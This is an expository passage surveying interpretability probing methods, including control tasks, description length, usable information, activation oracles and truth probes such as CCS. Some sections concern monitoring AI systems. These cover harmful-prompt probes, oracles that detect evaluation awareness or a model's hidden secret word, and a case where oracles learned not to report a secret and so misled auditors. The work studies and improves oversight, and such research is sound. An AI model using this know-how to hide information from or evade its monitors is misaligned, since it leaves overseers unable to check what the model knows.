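The evidence so far suggests that linear probes usually miss little in larger models. *PoolBench* (2026) compared them with small neural networks on a range of concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Both kinds of probe scored close to perfect on the easy concepts and near chance on the hard ones, many of which were syntactic. This is evidence against the idea that activations generally encode hard concepts in a form that any nonlinear probe would pick up. *PoolBench* goes too far in claiming that the result rules out detection by a more expressive probe, because detecting these concepts may take more labels than were available or a different form of probe.

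Safety monitoring offers some evidence on the other side. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained polynomial probes to recognise harmful prompts in four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using about 87,000 labelled training texts. The score of such a probe is

*s* = *w*₀ + *w*·*x* + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (*u*ₖᵣ·*x*)ᵏ,

where *k* runs from 2 to the highest degree, and *r* numbers the directions *u* that the probe learns for each degree. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues train that part first and freeze it, then add one degree at a time, so each new term can only refine the existing score. A monitor can stop after the linear part if the prompt is clearly harmful or harmless and compute the rest only in doubtful cases.

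Two directions of degree two are enough to solve the exclusive-or, because *x*₁*x*₂ = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)². One is enough for the country feature in the BlueDot puzzle. If harmful prompts differed from harmless ones in these ways, a polynomial probe should do much better than a linear one. On some of the models, the polynomial probes were up to 10% more accurate for particular categories of harmful prompt, but typical gains were smaller. The quadratic probes that Zhu and Khalili trained for a similar task were sometimes better than a linear probe and sometimes worse. Even a small average gain can matter for monitoring if it comes from a category of attack that the linear probe regularly misses.

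## When a flexible probe learns the task itself

A more flexible probe misses fewer patterns, but its successes are harder to interpret. The quadratic probe that solved the exclusive-or, for example, computed the answer itself. A large enough probe can also memorise an answer for each word if the activation reveals which word the model is reading, and it can do this just as well when the answers are nonsense.

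Researchers argued about how to deal with this in 2019 and 2020, using models that are tiny by 2026 standards. The argument has returned because some probes are now language models with billions of parameters.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise by training them on random labels. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use a word's context, for the part of speech of each word in a standard English corpus. Linguists had labelled every word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, choosing common tags more often, and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. They then trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same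 kind on the random ones. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

Nothing about grammar connects "dog" with its random tag, so a probe can only get it right by recognising the word and recalling the tag. The best it can do is to tag every word that appeared in its training data correctly and guess the rest. These were the results for ELMo's layer 1, in per cent:

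| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the probe with one large hidden layer has about 1.07 million. The extra weights improved accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 percentage points and on the random tags by 21.6. Testing on held-out sentences wouldn't have exposed the memorisation, because most of the words in those sentences also occur in the training data. Dropout, which was the usual way to restrain probes, randomly switches off units during training. It reduced the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers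 from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layers worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

A linear probe isn't always the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. In the control version, each word followed one fixed rule, attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% and 92.0%. The multilayer probe was less selective but 4.9 points more accurate on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that it may have found syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't extract.

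Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends it, but researchers don't always randomise the labels in the same way. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks trained on tasks such as matching brackets, and shuffled the labels between whole sequences. Its control probes stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline. Shuffling between sequences is a weaker test of memorisation than giving words random tags, because a probe can reuse a word's memorised tag when the word recurs in a new sentence, but can't reuse the memorised labels of one shuffled sequence on the next.

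### Selectivity and the ranking of layers

Earlier studies found that ELMo's layer 1 was better than layer 2 for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. The table gives accuracy on the real tags, with selectivity in brackets.

| Source of the activations | Linear probe | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.1 (1.6) |
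| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.3 (4.5) |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 (31.4) | 97.0 (8.8) |

Probes on layer 1 are more accurate but less selective than probes on layer 2. The multilayer probe is even slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on the untrained network, so someone could conclude from accuracy alone that layer 2 learned nothing about parts of speech during training.

Layer 2's advantage comes entirely from the control task. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes recognise individual words more easily in layer 1, which is closer to the input, and use them to guess the part of speech. That is plausible, since most words usually have the same part of speech. But the figures show only that words are harder to recognise in layer 2, not that layer 2 represents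 parts of speech better. For grammatical dependencies, the ranking of the layers changes with the probe, although the paper describes layer 2's advantage as consistent across probes. The bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2), and the probe with one hidden layer was more selective on layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its probe, a language model prompted for the tag, got 74.48% of the random tags right. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Results on ELMo also give reason to doubt the assumption. The same linear probe's accuracy on the random tags varied by layer, so control accuracy reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can recognise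 words in the activations.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between an activation *R* and a label *T*. For any probe *q*,

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T* | *R*),

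where H(*T*) is the label's entropy and H_q(*T* | *R*) the probe's average log loss. As with the Gaussian probe, a poor fit can only lower the estimate, so the best estimate comes from the probe with the lowest loss, however large that probe is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. In terms of mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues reply, there is no difference.

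Pimentel and colleagues' second argument undermines their own proposal. Computation can't add information, so a sentence's activations can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. They also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain if the numbers have unlimited precision. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its activations, so the two contain the same amount of information about its grammar. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well a sentence determines its grammar, which is a fact about language and not about the model. The same holds for an untrained network, as long as it also gives every sentence different activations.

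Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. A control task gives each word a random tag that is the same in every context, whereas in the real task "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control task removes an ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. A lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task as well as possible. Choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language also involves memorising a great deal.

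Hewitt and Liang noticed that the multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in *s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. They suspected that the probe was combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, which would make it a less faithful guide to what ELMo represents. Pimentel and colleagues disagree, arguing that the more complex probes made fewer errors overall and that a simple probe is therefore more likely to mislead.

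Pimentel and colleagues use a simpler input as the baseline instead of random labels. They replace the activation with a vector that depends only on the word, not its context, and measure how much information the real activation adds. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText in eleven languages, training 50 multilayer probes for each estimate and keeping the best. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the labels and changing the inputs are equivalent controls if both are random.

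For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than fastText's in only five languages. It was 0.16 bits higher in English, out of a total of 3.61, and 0.13 bits lower in Turkish. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven languages, by between 1.2% and 12.2% of the label's entropy.

The true difference can't be negative, because BERT's activation already identifies the word. The negative results therefore come from probes that couldn't extract everything from the data they had. Pimentel and colleagues set out to measure information, using the best probes they could train, but they partly measured how easy the information was to extract. They acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

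### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how well a probe can compress the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels well, she can send very little, but Bob also needs the probe that makes the predictions, so a complicated rule takes more bits to communicate than a simple one.

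With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on it, using the same random seed. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* classes and *S* blocks, the total length in bits is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y* from *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

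where *t*ᵢ is the number of labels sent after block *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on those labels, and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. Every term after the first is the probe's log loss on labels that it hasn't seen yet.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds, and Alice sends them in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe learns the pattern from that block and then needs only 0.2 bits per label, the other 900 labels take 180 bits, for a total of 280. With other activations, the probe might still do no better than chance after 100 labels and reach 0.2 bits per label only after 500. The total is then 100 + 400 + 100 = 600 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second pattern was much harder to learn.

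Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kbit) | Code, random tags (kbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
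| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took far more bits to send, because the probe had to learn each word's tag separately. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten sizes of multilayer probe. Accuracy wrongly favoured the random tags in eight of them, while the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length stayed the same.

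Code length ranks layer 1 above layer 2, the opposite of selectivity. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the control; accuracy on the real tags alone also favours layer 1. If Voita and Titov had subtracted the code length for the real tags from the code length for the random ones, they would have got 419 kbit for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, which would have put layer 2 ahead. Whether to subtract depends on what a researcher wants to know. The code length for the real tags shows how easily a probe can learn them from a layer by any means, including by recognising words. The control gives some idea of how much recognising words could have helped.

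Alice can also send the probe itself, using what Voita and Titov call a variational code, which counts the bits needed to specify each weight to a given precision as well as those needed to correct the remaining errors. Training then removes units that don't save more bits than they add. The probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, compared with 137 to 481 for random tags. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that variational codes often overstate the code length for neural networks, and that online codes are much tighter. On ELMo, however, the two methods gave similar lengths and the same ranking of layers.

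Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On another dataset, replacing the weights above ELMo's word embeddings with random ones lowered part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kbit. Mutual information would be the same for both networks if both preserved the whole sentence.

But description length still depends on the probe family. Alice and Bob have to agree on a kind of probe and a way of training it, and a linear probe would give a different total. All ten of Voita and Titov's settings were networks with one or two hidden layers, so the stable results don't show that probe families with very different assumptions would give similar totals.

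### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* builds the dependence on the probe family into the definition. For a family *V*, an activation *X* and a label *Y*, it defines

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average log loss of any probe in *V*,

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*),

where H_V(*Y*) is the lowest loss without the activation. The family must also let a probe ignore the activation and always give the same prediction, which ensures that the usable information is never negative.

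The paper illustrates the definition with an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the message contains almost no usable information for any ordinary text classifier. Decrypting it creates usable information, as the successive layers of ResNet-50 did for linear probes.

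The subscript in I_V shows that the amount of usable information depends on both the activation and the probe family *V*. Without it, a statement that an activation contains 0.3 bits of information about truth seems to describe the activation alone, which is a common mistake. For an exclusive-or between two coordinates, the usable information is 0 bits if *V* contains only logistic regressions on those coordinates, and 1 bit if the probes may also use their product. Both figures are correct because they refer to different families. Hewitt and Liang's dispute with Pimentel and colleagues is partly about which *V* to use, since mutual information allows every possible probe.

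The definition doesn't determine which family is right. It also assumes the best probe in the family, which training may not find, as with the Gaussian probe on BERT, and it ignores how many labels are needed to find that probe. Hewitt and Liang's random tags would be highly usable for a large multilayer family, since each word determines its tag, but the online code would be longer because the probe has to learn each tag.

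Limited data matters only when researchers estimate the quantity. The paper proves a bound on the error of an estimate from *n* examples. The bound usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but it is looser for flexible families because it grows with the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its probes can fit random noise.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version, which measures how much an activation adds for a given probe family once another variable is known. If that variable is the word, a researcher could directly measure how much a layer reveals about part of speech beyond the word's identity. This measure is closer to what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know about ELMo's layers than the one they got by subtracting the accuracy on random tags.

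### Nonlinear maps and interventions

Researchers can try to settle this debate by changing the activations and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't help if the researcher uses a sufficiently flexible function to decide what to change.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, a network might receive a left pair and a right pair of vectors and have to decide whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. A researcher who suspects that the network first computes whether each pair matches trains an alignment map, an invertible function that converts an activation into new coordinates, some of which should store the result for the left pair. To test the map, the researcher replaces the values of those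 coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, without limits on the alignment map, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and network that meet five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and at every layer some activation must lead to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation, work out the value the algorithm would have computed, and turn each swap into an activation that produces the required answer.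 Two incompatible algorithms for the same task could therefore both pass the test perfectly.

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. To see whether training can find similar maps, they used reversible neural networks. In a small network trained on the equality task, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer easy to manipulate there. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. A nonlinear map also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights.

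They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, with the recipient's name as the right answer. Only the two larger models learned to do this. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned models of every size with an algorithm for the task, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. In the largest model, the most complex map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's alignment improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

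Even flexible maps sometimes failed. For an algorithm that copied the first vector in the equality task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear ones were still too small. Accuracy was also low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, which suggests that the map had learned something about particular names, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes learned the tags of particular words. A linear map is less able to do this, but using one assumes that the model encodes the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards that assumption but can't justify it formally.

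### Language models as probes

The most flexible probes in use are language models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions in ordinary language about the original's activations. The copy reads a question containing placeholder tokens, such as "? ? ? Is this statement true?". After its second layer, it adds an activation *v* from the original model to its own activation *h* at each placeholder:

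*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Dividing by ‖*v*‖ gives every inserted activation the same strength relative to *h*. It also prevents the oracle from reading information stored only in an activation's length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predictions of the text before or after the activations. A researcher can then ask the oracle about something that nobody has trained a probe for. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. The paper averages over both orders of the two answers to cancel any preference for the later one.

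An oracle can answer such a question in two ways without reading the model's beliefs. It can reconstruct the original text from the activations and judge whether it looks like a test, which researchers call text inversion. It can also answer from its own general knowledge. A linear probe can't do either to the same extent, because it can't interpret a paragraph and has no general knowledge about AI evaluations.

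Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025; not the Li who led the Othello study) tested earlier decoders of this kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if it is available from the model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. In their first experiment, decoders received activations from a text that named a country, then answered questions such as which currency the country uses. As a control, the same language model received the text but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, a trained decoder and the text-only control both averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B, the decoder averaged 61% and the control 68%. Researchers had used these questions to show that decoders worked, but the language model answered them at least as well from the text alone.

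To check whether text inversion was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct text from activations and gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary language model. The language model matched or beat the trained decoder on four of the six question sets. It did worse on the other two, both about athletes, so text inversion may not explain everything.

In their strongest control, Li and colleagues gave the target model and the decoder different knowledge. They trained target models on invented biographies, then gave these models a person's name and had the decoder answer questions about that person's country, favourite food and so on. When the invented facts matched what the names suggested, the trained decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers fitted the original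 facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The decoder got nothing right when both the people and the answers were fantasy inventions, so it had mostly been inferring its answers from the names.

Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment by teaching the fantasy facts to the decoder and not to the target. A faithful decoder should have had nothing to report, but the trained decoder gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers in the larger set of facts made for decoder training. But the decoder must have supplied even the list of possible answers, since the target had never seen it.

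Karvonen and colleagues repeated the biography test on their oracles, using shuffled facts. Accuracy on open-weight models rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training data, and reached 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. These figures are low, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that the target models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts may therefore have been hard to find in the activations by any method.

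Better evidence comes from models trained to hide a secret word while giving hints about it. The word is not in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt doesn't reveal it, and an oracle trained only on the original model could not have learned it during training. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Some decoders can therefore report privileged information, but the fluency of a report doesn't show whether it contains any.

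In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked about the second. Another language model wrote the questions to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles invented fewer details but, according to Bauer and colleagues, still do so frequently. Further training on a set of narrow tasks never made the oracles better than simple linear probes on those tasks.

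A general-purpose decoder can also understate what the activations contain. An earlier evaluation found oracles near chance at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter the user or agree too readily. Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle usually answered "No" whatever the question, which gave it an accuracy of 0.50. When they instead used the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83.

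Open-ended answers have no such score, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a test in which about half of them were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the oracle the same question several times and keeping an answer only when most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, requiring 80% agreement among ten responses raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the cases. This filters out random guesses, but an error that the oracle makes every time will still pass.

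Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) produced an error of that kind in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words, then trained a new oracle on each version's activations. In the clearest condition, oracles were worst at naming a model's secret word when they had been trained on a model with the same secret. They named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. Linear probes could still decode the word inside the same-secret oracles, so the information had reached them, but they had learned not to report it. An auditor who relied on such an oracle could conclude that the model had no secret, when a much simpler probe would have found one.

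## Probes for what a model takes to be true

A linear probe can't make up an answer as an activation oracle can, but it can still detect something other than what its designer intended. Researchers build many probes to recover latent knowledge, information a model holds internally that its output may not reveal. For example, a model might repeat a popular misconception even though its activations distinguish the misconception from the truth. Most truth probes are linear, so they differ mainly in how training selects the direction, and that difference alone can change the conclusion about what a model knows.

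### Mass-mean and logistic directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether one direction separates true from false statements on any subject. Besides the city statements, they used statements about Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'") and comparisons of numbers. They also negated the city and Spanish statements with "not" and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". Finally, they added three less tidy datasets from other researchers.

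They also had to rule out the possibility that a probe detects plausible text rather than truth. One dataset therefore contains text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Negated statements help too, because the false ones are often more plausible than the true ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability this model assigns to it was 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations.

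Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe is LDA when the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, and the plain difference in means otherwise. On the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, mass-mean probes generalised worse to new kinds of statement than logistic regression did. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the two did about equally well. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, regardless of method.

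The two methods differed much more in how strongly adding their directions to the activations made the model accept false Spanish statements. The table adds results for other training data and a larger model to the earlier figures of 0.13 and 0.77, on the same scale from 0 (no effect) to 1.

| Training statements | 13B: logistic | 13B: mass-mean | 70B: logistic | 70B: mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
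| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The mass-mean direction has a large advantage in the 13-billion-parameter model but a much smaller one in the 70-billion-parameter model, at least for probes trained on facts. In the reverse experiment, which made the larger model reject true statements, all the directions trained on facts scored between 0.89 and 1.03, and logistic regression sometimes did better.

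Part of the mass-mean probe's advantage may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same score on that probe as the average true statement. For the mass-mean probe, this push is the whole difference between the class means. For any other linear probe, its length is the length of that difference times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A logistic direction with a cosine of 0.2 would get a push a fifth as long. The mass-mean push worked better in the experiment, but the experiment doesn't show how the two directions would compare with pushes of equal length.

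The last row of the table also gives a reason not to treat a causal effect as proof that a direction represents truth. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of factual statements, but their mass-mean direction changed the smaller model's judgements almost as much as the one trained on cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it had this effect because true Spanish statements are also much more probable than false ones.

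A later blog post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, compared eight ways of fitting a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B-chat. It trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets and tested each probe on all the datasets. The fitting method made little difference, except that LDA did better than the mass-mean probe on the kind of data it was trained on but worse on other kinds. Marks replied that he had found the same. One would expect this if LDA exploits correlations between coordinates that don't hold in other kinds of data.

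From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes achieved more than 80% of the best available probe's accuracy on other datasets. A weak probe can score well on this measure if the best probe is also weak. For example, if the best probe were right 62.5% of the time, a coin toss would reach 80% of its accuracy. The post's author checked the best accuracies and considered them sensible, but did not publish them.

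### Contrast-consistent search

Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe need labels, which nobody can supply for facts that a model knows and people don't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

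For each question, CCS creates two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The most obvious difference between their activations is the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No". A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that the texts are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

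(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, so CCS can't score below 50%.

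Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels and 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often. These averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the datasets. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seemed to show that CCS can recover knowledge even when the model's output is wrong.

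But a probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without revealing knowledge missing from those answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of logistic regression probes. On science questions, the probe for GPT-J was right 88.6% of the time and the model 84.1%. Most disagreements arose where at least one of the two was uncertain. The probes were better calibrated, and on some questions the model was confidently right while the probe was unsure. Only one of three datasets had a significant number of cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

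The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kinds of questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

### Arbitrary features and planted opinions

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy the CCS loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can satisfy it perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe that gives *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

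The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice. They made the usual pairs by adding "positive" or "negative" to film reviews, and ended both texts in each pair with the same random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, CCS's accuracy in judging the reviews fell to 50%. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, CCS instead predicted the random word with 100% accuracy.

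A direction that represented only the random word would not give a low loss, because both texts in a pair end with that word. The probe has to score the "positive" text high and the "negative" text low for "Banana", and do the reverse for "Shed", so it needs a direction for the exclusive-or of the random word and the text's label. Sam Marks found directions of this kind for other pairs of features in LLaMA-2-13B, though the finding may not be general. Such directions do not harm a probe trained on labels for the reviews, but the CCS loss does not favor a direction for truth over any of them.

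A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When each prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random, CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With another model, an instruction-tuned T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. When the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion of texts about companies.

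Two simpler unsupervised methods also failed. One takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most (their first principal component), and the other sorts activations into two clusters. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that all three methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is between the two answer words, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

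Labels would remove this ambiguity, since Alice's random opinions don't match them. But Burns and colleagues meant CCS for cases where people can't provide labels, and in those cases nobody can check whether it has found truth or an opinion.

### Negation and what coherence can establish

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained with labels can fail too. Their probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers, based on an earlier design and trained on activations from a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on other subjects labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On scientific statements negated with "not" or "doesn't", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

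Levinstein and Herrmann then added more training data, including the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific statements rose to only 53–60%. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. More flexible probes did not solve the problem, because nothing in the original training data distinguished this feature from truth.

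CCS did no better on pairs of statements and their negations. Its loss was close to perfect, between 0.003 and 0.013, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to recognise "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's average activation. They report similar outcomes for many variants, but the figures given here come from a probe with a hidden layer, which makes it nonlinear. Subtracting the averages stops a linear probe from giving the two groups different average scores, but a nonlinear probe can still tell them apart by the spread of their activations.

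Levinstein and Herrmann also object that logical coherence can't single out truth, however well a probe achieves it. Take any statement *x* and any property *P*, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability require that

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for "true". Requiring the probabilities to obey further laws would rule out some properties but leave many others.

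Labels don't fully solve this problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they can establish. Nearly all of these are also easy to verify, acceptable to say and present in textbooks. A probe that detected any of those properties instead of truth would do well in training and testing, but might fail on facts that no textbook contains, where a probe for latent knowledge would be most useful.

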